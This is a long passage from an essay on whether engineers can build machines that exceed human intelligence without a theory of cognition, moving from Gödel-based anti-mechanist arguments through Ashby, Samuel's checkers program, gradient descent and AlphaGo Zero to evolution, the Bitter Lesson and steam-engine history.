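4. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of *F*′ is true.
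5. But *F*′ cannot prove that statement, although it contains everything that I can prove.

Penrose concludes that the first assumption is false. Chalmers thinks the problem is in the second step, because the assumption that I know I am sound leads to a contradiction by itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection using the Knower Paradox. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence to be true". If I knew it, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know it. But this proves that the sentence is true, so I seem to know it after all. This paradox does not involve machines, so a similar contradiction in Penrose's argument is not good evidence that people are not machines.

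In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, the logician Stanisław Krajewski (2020) argues that supporters of Lucas and Penrose's argument must accept a falsehood if they apply it mechanically. Suppose they have a mechanical procedure that takes any machine whose theorems are all true and produces a statement that the machine cannot prove. Because the procedure is mechanical, some machine proves exactly the statements that the procedure produces. If those statements were all true, one could apply the procedure to that machine and get a statement that the machine cannot prove. But the machine proves every statement the procedure produces, so at least one of them must be false. A defender can answer that the procedure is not mechanical, but this is close to assuming what Lucas and Penrose set out to prove.

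### A machine that people could find but not identify

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he drew a weaker conclusion, now known as Gödel's disjunction. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. Both might be true, although Gödel thought only the first was.

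Krajewski quotes a summary that Gödel gave the logician Hao Wang in 1972. Gödel said that, as far as anyone had proved, "there may exist (and even be empirically discoverable) a theorem-proving machine" equivalent to mathematical intuition, but that nobody could prove it was equivalent, or even that it produced only correct theorems of elementary number theory.

In 1941 the logician Emil Post had reached a conclusion much closer to the everyday objection. He rejected the inference that man is not a machine and concluded only that man cannot *construct* a machine which does all the thinking he can. His reason was that the machine's makers can prove a theorem that it does not prove. This holds if they understand the machine well enough to prove that it is consistent. The makers of a trained network usually do not understand it that well, so Post's conclusion does not apply to a machine that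 people find by trial. Such a machine could be what Gödel called empirically discoverable.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf identified a further assumption in Lucas's argument, that constructing a machine's Gödel statement requires a good understanding of the procedure the machine follows. If the human mind is a formal system, it may be far too complicated for anyone to understand in this way. On this view, Lucas's argument shows at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend any system that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might well help him write the statement down, because a computer can construct it from a description of the system. But he would still not know that the system was consistent, or therefore that the statement was true.

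Putnam later accused Penrose of overlooking a similar possibility, a program that people have in full but cannot understand. Penrose had discussed only programs that people know and programs that they do not. Trained neural networks have since made programs of the kind he overlooked common. Penrose thought it absurd that mathematicians might be following an algorithm too obscure for them to know that it is valid, because mathematics consists of simple and obvious steps. He also doubted that natural selection could produce such an algorithm, since the slightest mutation would tend to make it useless. Krajewski answers that an improbable process is still logically possible. Neural networks also weaken Penrose's argument about mutation, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes the output only slightly, and gradient descent depends on this.

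There is a more exact way to describe what a machine could know about itself. In the 1980s William Reinhardt studied a formal language of arithmetic with an added symbol *K*, for "the machine knows that". Let *φ* be a statement about a number *x*, and let *W*ₑ be the set of numbers that program number *e* lists. Reinhardt compared two claims:

- *K* ∃*e* ∀*x* (*Kφ* ↔ *x* ∈ *W*ₑ)
- ∃*e* *K* ∀*x* (*Kφ* ↔ *x* ∈ *W*ₑ)

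The part in brackets means that program *e* lists exactly the numbers of which the machine knows *φ*. The first formula means that the machine knows *some* program does this, while the second means that there is a *particular* program the machine knows to do this. A detective may similarly know that one of six guests took the ring without knowing which one.

Reinhardt proved that a machine cannot know which machine it is under standard assumptions about knowledge, one of which is that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true. He conjectured that, under the same assumptions, a machine can know that it is a machine without knowing which one. Timothy Carlson proved this in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) proves a weaker version of Carlson's result by more elementary methods.

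Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, instead constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful. These idealised machines cannot have perfect self-knowledge, because none can know both exactly which program it is and that it is truthful. Mathematicians can prove that such machines exist despite this limit.

Suppose a company trains a program *M* to prove theorems of arithmetic, and *M* happens to be able to prove exactly what human mathematicians could prove with unlimited time. If the mathematicians could prove both that *M* is their equal and that everything they can prove is true, they could also prove that *M* is consistent and that its Gödel statement is therefore true. But *M* cannot prove that statement, so it would not be their equal. The mathematicians therefore cannot prove both claims.

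This does not hinder the company. Its engineers can test *M* on statements that mathematicians have already settled and adjust the weights whenever *M* gets one wrong. They never need to prove that *M* is equal to a mathematician, and if *M* passes a million varied tests, they will have good evidence that it is. Shapiro (2006) argues similarly in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, that if an idealised version of him is a certain Turing machine (a computer with unlimited memory), he cannot prove that he is that machine, but he may have very good inductive evidence for it.

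These theorems apply even less to a machine that could prove more than people can, because it would not be equivalent to the human mind. People could benefit from its work without a general proof of its reliability, since they could check its formal proofs one at a time. Without a general proof, however, they would have no guarantee that the machine would never assert a falsehood, no matter how much they tested it.

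### Charlesworth's theorem about actual people

Gödel's argument for his disjunction concerns an idealised mathematician who never makes a mistake. The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth objects in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) that real people make many mistakes. If a person's reasoning were a formal system of the usual kind, a single contradiction would let that person prove every statement, true or false. Charlesworth therefore looked for a limit that applies to people who make mistakes.

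He asks whether human cognition could ever fully comprehend its own inputs and outputs, meaning the questions people face and the answers they give. He takes his standard of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person does not really understand something until after "teaching it to a *computer*". By this standard, researchers must write a program that accurately reproduces people's answers and must also comprehend the program.

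Charlesworth treats a person, or any finite group of people, as a function from questions to answers, with each question and answer coded as a whole number. Only the first answer counts, and they may not have outside help. He assumes the widely accepted thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any computation, but not that people are consistent or reason by formal rules. His theorem is that at least one of two things is true of any such person or group: no computer program can accurately reproduce their answers, or they cannot correctly answer a particular question about whether a certain program ever stops running. If a program does reproduce their answers, a computer can construct the question from that program.

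The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no computer program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will stop. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that program *P* gives exactly the answers that Alice would give. A programmer can use *P* to write another program, *D*, which works out how Alice would answer the question "Does *D* stop?" and then does the opposite. If she would answer that it stops, *D* runs for ever. If she would answer that it does not, *D* stops. If she would give no answer, *D* waits for ever. Alice therefore cannot answer the question correctly, even though it has a correct answer.

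Anyone else who has *P* and knows Alice's answer can give the correct one by reversing it. Alice can do the same afterwards, but her official answer is already wrong. Charlesworth also applies the theorem to groups, so everyone alive together would have such a question too. So would every AI system, and even a rock, because it never answers. The theorem therefore cannot show that people are better than machines, or that machines cannot exceed people.

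It may also show less about Alice than it seems to. If she answers only finitely many questions in her life, a program that lists her answers reproduces them all, so the first alternative is false for her. The second must then be true, but perhaps only because the question about *D* contains all of *P* and she would die before she finished reading it. Critics of Lucas have made a similar point about the finite output of a human life, and he replied that what matters is what a mind could do in principle. Charlesworth cannot easily give the same reply, because he set out to avoid such idealisations.

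Even if Charlesworth's theorem is accepted as a limit on understanding, it does not rule out a program that reproduces human cognition. If such a program is possible, the theorem implies only that there is a question the person or group cannot answer correctly. Knuth's standard counts programming as part of understanding, so it does not imply that every kind of building requires understanding. Engineers who trained a network until it answered exactly as Alice does would have simulated her without meeting Charlesworth's standard, because they would not comprehend the network's algorithm. A machine would also not have to reproduce Alice's answers to exceed her, since some of them are wrong.

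### McGinn and consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may be permanently unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that thing. Monkeys are cognitively closed to the concept of an electron, and he thinks people are closed to whatever links the brain to experience. People can examine their experiences through introspection, but this doesn't show them their neurons. When they observe the brain, even with microscopes and scanners, they find neurons but no experiences, and the concepts scientists introduce to explain those observations don't lead them to experience either. McGinn therefore argues that no human method can reveal the link between the two.

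Some philosophers reply that scientists often form concepts quite unlike anything they observe, and that nobody can know in advance what future scientists will be able to grasp. But even if McGinn is right, his argument is about why there is something it is like to see red or be in pain, not about how people tell red from green, play chess or find a proof. Researchers can describe these abilities by what people do and score a machine on them without settling whether it feels anything.

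McGinn's argument also leaves open the possibility that people could *make* a conscious machine. He believes the link between brain and experience is natural, and evolution produced conscious animals although nothing in the process understood that link. But engineers trying to make a conscious machine by trial and error would need a test of success. The rules of chess determine whether a machine has won, but if McGinn is right, nobody has a comparable way to determine whether it is conscious, so the engineers might succeed without ever finding out.

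## How a machine can outperform its designer

Even if engineers can build a capable machine without a theory of the mind, it may seem that the machine can't exceed them, because it does only what they have arranged for it to do. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

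In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed over this principle in the journal *Science*. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a checkers (draughts) program that had learned to beat Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote it. Samuel published a reply four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

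Samuel accepted that his program could beat him, and had announced it himself the year before. He and Wiener disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program. In one sense, a programmer puts in everything that follows from the program. Someone who writes a program to list prime numbers has put in the ten-thousandth prime, even if she doesn't know it is 104,729. Samuel's principle is true in this sense, but it places no limit on how well a machine can perform. If the principle instead meant that programmers get out only what they already know, it would place a limit, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample.

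Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but said this could take them longer than the machine takes to act, so they might notice a mistake too late to stop it. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Whether people can control a machine that outperforms them is a separate question from whether they can build one.

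In 1950, Alan Turing answered one version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been too hasty in working out what they would do. He thought people deny that machines can surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

His more important answer was that a machine could learn. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would take fifty years to write that many. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, similar to a child's mind, and then teaching it. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. Someone who can get a machine to learn need not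 know how to do what it has learned.

### Ashby's account of selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out in more detail how a machine could outperform its designer. He wrote a paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer (1952), and then *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), collected in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He started from the idea that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possible ones. A chess player selects one of the legal moves, and a government selects one of its possible policies.

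Producing possible answers is easy. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so a sequence of about 73 left or right turns can encode any of them. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, encode this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Nobody can learn trigonometry from these collisions, because they encode false equations just as readily. Ashby remarked that a child who learns mathematics becomes less productive, because the child stops writing down false equations.

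A machine that selects therefore needs a source of varied candidates, a test that separates acceptable candidates from the rest, and a way of retaining what passes. Ashby built a device called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and each box affected the others. Ashby wanted all four needles to stay near the centre. Whenever they did not, a switching mechanism kept changing the conditions inside the boxes, using settings from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. The switching then stopped, which left the successful setting in place. There were about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed. A bystander could reset the connections at random and the machine would find a new solution.

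But Ashby had chosen the test, so a critic could say that he had indirectly chosen the solution too. He agreed, but replied that a small choice can set off a much larger one. By the standard measure of information, picking one of *N* equally likely options is a selection of log₂ *N* bits. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber knows of only two, Brown and Green, and picks Green, a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby compared this to a stoker who keeps all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal. The stoker doesn't violate conservation of energy, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

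Because somebody had already compiled the directory, the example shows that the man did not have to know the number himself, but not that a machine can find an answer nobody knows. The homeostat is better evidence for that, since no one had listed the settings that worked.

Ashby presented his argument in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings on cybernetics. The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information, and that the real question was whether the person or the machine could gather statistics faster.

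They were right about randomness, since a table of random numbers contains no information about needles, and a machine that tried the settings in order would also have found one that worked. Turing had given the similar example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st attempt. Drawing numbers at random also works, and has the advantage that nobody has to keep track of the numbers already tried. The new information comes from the test, because each trial reveals something about the world that the designer may not have known. The editor's introduction to Ashby's papers therefore describes the true designer of such a machine as its explicit designer together with the environment from which it gets information.

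The point about statistics is also sound, but it supports Ashby. If a machine outperforms its designer by gathering more evidence, it has an obvious advantage when it can run a thousand trials to the designer's one. Its gain also depends on how much it learns from each trial. Turing noted that when a pupil learns only from rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of them. A machine taught only this way might need an impossible number of rewards and punishments.

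Ashby took this difficulty seriously. Suppose that a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. If the test responds only when all the components are right, the machine may have to try 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Even at a million trials per microsecond, this would take far longer than the age of the universe. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second. Similarly, a burglar can open a combination lock much faster if each wheel clicks at the right number than if the lock merely opens or stays shut.

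The theoretical minimum is lower still, at log₂(100¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 6,644 answers, if every answer rules out half the remaining combinations. Most real problems lie between these extremes. Ashby expected social and economic problems to divide into partly independent pieces, though he admitted that nobody had properly explored the question. He also pointed out that people can test candidates in a model instead of the real world. Le Verrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while searching with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.

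### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had a harder test to provide than Ashby did. A player wins at checkers when the opponent cannot move, but a computer could not calculate far enough ahead to find out which moves lead there. He estimated that a complete exploration of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and, even on an extremely fast machine, would take 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

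*score* = *piece advantage* + *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*t*₁₆

Each *t* was a measurable feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and each *w* was its weight. In his 1959 paper, he described how the program found the weights.

Samuel supplied the rules, the method of looking ahead and a list of 38 features that he thought might matter for good play. He also fixed the term for piece advantage, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. He did not specify which 16 features to use or what their weights should be, or even whether a feature was good, with a positive weight, or bad, with a negative one.

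The program found the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it calculated later in the game by looking ahead from the new position. The later score was usually more reliable because it reflected more of the actual play. If the earlier score was too low, the program raised the weights of features that had counted in the position's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. If the earlier score was too high, it did the reverse.

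Much of this training was self-play, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel wanted this drastic change because small adjustments can lead to a formula that no further small adjustment improves, even though a very different one would be much better. Wiener's account of the program leaves out these interventions.

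In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights fluctuated wildly. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel then made several changes, including to how often the program brought in new features, and in another 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. After 13 or 14 of these games, the program had found that many of the features had started with the wrong sign. According to Samuel, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

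Samuel's checkers program is a fairly clear counterexample to the principle that a machine cannot outperform its designer. Samuel could not have written the final formula himself, because he didn't know what the weights should be. But the ideas in the formula were all his. Expert players used some concepts that he could not define well enough to program, and he found no satisfactory way to have the program invent new features. The program also had odd gaps in its play. After the first 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one king in a particular corner, which a competent player can do.

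A designer who plays checkers only moderately well is not very hard to beat. The biographical sketch *Arthur Lee Samuel* says that Samuel's program later beat the Connecticut state champion, but *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, by the researchers behind Chinook, a much later checkers program, says the program "never lived up to the billing". Samuel also began to draw on human experts by using the many volumes of annotated checkers games that mark good and bad moves, as the obituary *Arthur Samuel* explains. But Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the improved program still could not outplay the masters.

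### How gradient descent replaces blind trial

When a setting of the homeostat failed, the failure gave no information about which setting to try next. Samuel's program improved on this because the error in a score indicated which weights to raise and which to lower. Gradient descent extends this method to networks with millions of weights.

The advantage is easy to estimate. Let a network have *n* weights, and let *g* be the list of all the slopes ∂*L*/∂*w*, which describes how the measured error *L* changes as each weight changes. Treat a change to all the weights as a step of length *s* in a space with *n* dimensions. For a small step at an angle *θ* to the steepest way down, the error falls by about

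*s* · |*g*| · cos *θ*

Gradient descent steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so cos *θ* is 1, where *θ* is the angle between a step and that direction. When the number of dimensions *n* is large, a random step is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to that direction, and the size of cos *θ* is typically only about 1/√*n*. For a network with 23 million weights, √*n* is about 4,800. Half of all random steps increase the error, and a typical one that reduces it does so by only about 1/4,800 as much as a gradient descent step of the same length.

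Engineers could instead find the downhill direction by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but a single step would take 23 million runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs. It resembles the lock whose wheels click, because it shows which way to adjust each weight. The comparison holds only for small steps, because changing one weight alters the effects of others, so the computer must recalculate the slopes after each step.

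Ashby had seen why something like this would work. He wrote that when a small change in a solution changes its quality only slightly, one can often go directly to the best solution without trying every combination. He gave aircraft design as an example, and noted that progress is slower near the speed of sound, where the behaviour of air changes abruptly. He thought chess was hard because moving a rook by one square can ruin a position. Gradient descent has the same limitation, because it needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights, and a game's result switches abruptly between a win and a loss.

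### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided this problem in Go. Their earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no human games.

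The program has one network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate, *v*, of who will win. Training then runs in a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which ones to pursue. This search usually picks better moves than the network does without it.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Some randomness in the choice of moves keeps the games from all being alike.
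3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to those from the search, and its estimate moves closer to the actual result.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the measured error is

*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *π* is the probability that the search gave to each move, and *p* is the one that the network gave to it. This error does vary smoothly with the weights, even though *z* does not. The method is also close to Samuel's. Both programs train a quick judgement to agree with a slower one that looks further ahead, and the improved judgement then makes the next search better.

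After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A professional who played three games a day for fifty years would play about 55,000 games, so the program played about ninety careers' worth in its first three days. Human players had no chance in this contest over gathering statistics, which Bigelow and Wiesner described.

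A program that learns to copy experts learns their mistakes too. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

The designers supplied the rules, including how to score a finished game, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They also chose the search method and a type of network suited to patterns on a grid. They did not supply opening moves, a list of features like Samuel's, or strategic advice. The program discovered many of the standard corner sequences that players had developed over centuries, and later shifted toward variations that those players had not known. It learned about ladders only late in its training, although beginners usually learn this simple pattern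 of pursuit early. This suggests that it did not just retrace the human way of learning the game.

The Go program's success shows that the first three premises can hold together. Its training process found what its makers did not know, its play could be tested without relying on their opinions, and it kept improving past the level of the best players. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games without consequences. Language models learned first from text that people wrote, so it is much less obvious that they can exceed people in the same way.

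### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection is a much older process of this kind. Mutation and the mixing of genes produce variation, survival and reproduction test it, and inheritance keeps what passes. Turing compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, complained that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it, which he thought absurd. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to reject it. Dennett calls the result "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build towers with intricate ventilation, although no termite has a plan of the tower. Dennett sees Turing's work as a second case, since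 a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In his view, evolution built comprehension itself out of simpler competences, so comprehension can't have been necessary at the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution to show that producing intelligence does not require understanding it. Others go further and argue that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so fairly soon. David Chalmers has a version of this argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined it in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and found two serious gaps.

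People would observe that intelligence had evolved on their planet however unlikely that was. Suppose it evolves on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰. A large enough universe will still have some planets where it evolves, and everyone who wonders about the matter will live on one of them. Let *E* be the observation that intelligence evolved here. If *P*(*E* | easy) and *P*(*E* | hard) are both close to 1 for anyone able to make the observation, *E* is hardly any evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

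Some philosophers hold that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, which would favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use and that each has some strange consequences. They find firmer evidence in animals outside the human line of descent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses had at most a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses solve problems and learn. People would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent, so octopus intelligence is evidence that this much intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck. It is not evidence about the step from apes to people, which happened only once.

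The other gap is the amount of computing required. Even if evolution found intelligence easily, it had an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years to do it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom allows for about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, each taking at least a thousand operations a second to simulate in a simple way. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about ten billion billion years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that such a simulation would stay out of reach even if computers kept improving at their historical rate for another century.

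Engineers don't have to repeat all of evolution, because they can select for intelligence alone, whereas natural selection also favored animals that resisted parasites, survived droughts and found mates. Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than natural selection, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will correct it. Gradient descent is faster for a similar reason. But nobody knows how much of the work these shortcuts save. Without knowing that, we can't infer from evolution's success that engineers will succeed soon.

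Evolution supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point, but it is poor evidence that producing intelligence is easy. It is an even weaker precedent for exceeding human intelligence, because it has produced nothing on Earth with greater general intelligence than people have.

### The Bitter Lesson

In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers have repeatedly overestimated the value of their own knowledge. They build what they know about a problem into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses growing computing power overtakes their work. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can make use of ever more computing power.

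Sutton gives examples from several fields. In 1997, most chess researchers were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, because they had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced methods that searched images for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and build in only general methods that can find and capture this complexity.

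The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that these systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. His main example is the networks that recognise objects in photographs. Their designers arrange the connections so that the same detector operates on every part of the image, which means the network does not have to learn that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. People also choose each network's layout, label huge numbers of photographs for it, and design special chips to run it. Brooks added that the growth in computing power was slowing, so nobody could count on it to make up for a lack of ideas.

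Brooks is right that these systems contain human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero does too, since its network also applies the same detectors across the whole board. But his examples don't show that builders need a theory of cognition. It is a fact about cats and photographs that a cat remains a cat wherever it appears in the picture, and designers can use that fact without knowing how people recognise cats. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early network of this kind, did draw on experiments on the visual system of cats, but he used a partial finding about the brain rather than a theory of how it sees.

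Sutton chose his examples after the fact, and all of them are successes of search and learning on problems with plenty of data or a clear test. An essay about fields that computers have not mastered might be less encouraging. His examples do support the claim that, when a problem allows many trials and has a good test, knowledge of how people solve it tends to matter less as computers improve.

### Where selection fails

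Selection can find only what its candidates include. Whatever its weights, Samuel's program could not use a concept that was neither in his list of features nor a combination of them. A large neural network can represent far more possibilities than such a list, which is a major reason for its success, but it still can't recover information that is missing from its inputs. No amount of training will teach a network given only chest X-rays to diagnose a condition that leaves no trace on them.

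Even when a solution is among the candidates, the search may never reach it. A task is *checkable* if someone who could not have found the answer can still test it reliably and with little effort. Finding the key to a modern cipher is checkable, because the right key turns gibberish into readable text. But a key with one wrong digit still produces gibberish, so the test cannot reveal that a guess is close. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. Selection works well only when partial success is visible, or when people can divide the problem into parts and test each one.

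A faulty test causes a different kind of failure, because the machine may get better at the wrong thing. Samuel remarked that if he reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, his program would learn to lose its pieces more and more effectively. His method also rewarded agreement between a position's score and its score after further play. He noticed that a formula that only counted the squares on the board would achieve perfect agreement, because the number of squares never changes, but would be useless for choosing a move. The fixed term for piece advantage ruled this out. Ashby was less careful when he imagined asking a machine for a stable society with fewer than 100,000 people out of work, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A brutal dictatorship might meet all of these conditions.

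The trials must also resemble the situations in which people will use the machine. Samuel found that an opponent's bad moves often made his program learn the wrong lessons, because it attributed advantages to its own moves when they came from the opponent's mistakes. Self-play has a related weakness, because a program plays only against opponents that its own training produces. People have since beaten very strong Go programs with strategies that those programs had rarely encountered.

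Finally, the trials must be practical to repeat. Losing a game of Go does almost no harm, but a government that tests an economic policy may wait ten years for the result and cannot return the country to its earlier state to test another. Simulated trials are easier to repeat, but a policy that succeeds in a simulation will succeed in the country only if the simulation is accurate about whatever affects the result. Wiener's extreme example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if their scoring differed from what people wanted, it might find a policy that won the games but would destroy the country in a real war.

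## Working devices that came before their theories

Engineers developed steam engines through trial and measurement, and the engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before physicists worked out how heat relates to mechanical work. Surgeons used ether for decades before anyone could explain well how it makes a patient unconscious. People who think AI can advance without a theory of cognition often cite such cases. But the makers usually knew something relevant, so how far each case supports the argument depends on what the makers knew and measured.

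### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end rose and lifted water from a mine.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in an interview in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), names three seventeenth-century scientific insights behind the steam engine: the properties of steam, that people live at the bottom of an atmosphere, and that a vacuum is possible. Many historians of science instead credit the engine to tinkering, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*. Neither side thinks that Newcomen had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat can do.

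Engineers measured the performance of steam engines before they could explain it. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes needed to raise 48 to 440 hogsheads of water an hour from various depths. Around 1770 the civil engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine and ran more than a hundred trials on it, changing one feature at a time. The large engines he then designed did nearly twice as much work per bushel of coal as typical ones.

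James Watt made a bigger improvement after he repaired a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because the cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, and the next steam had to heat it up again. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Watt had measurements and a partial theory, since the chemist Joseph Black had explained to him how much heat water absorbs when it boils. But he did not know how good an engine could be. Sadi Carnot worked that out in 1824, and in its modern form his result is that the largest fraction of heat an engine can turn into work is

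1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

where *T*ₕ is the temperature of the boiler and *T*꜀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16%. Watt's engines achieved a few per cent.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes thermodynamics as arguably the first branch of physics that scientists developed to improve an existing technology. Rudolf Diesel later used thermodynamics to design his engine.

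### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, started from published figures. Engineers calculated the lift *L* on a wing as

*L* = *k* · *S* · *V*² · *C*

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is the speed of the air and *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant *k* describes how hard moving air pushes on a flat plate. Its usual value, 0.005 in pounds, feet and miles per hour, went back to a table that Smeaton had published in 1759. The Wrights took *C* from the measurements of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

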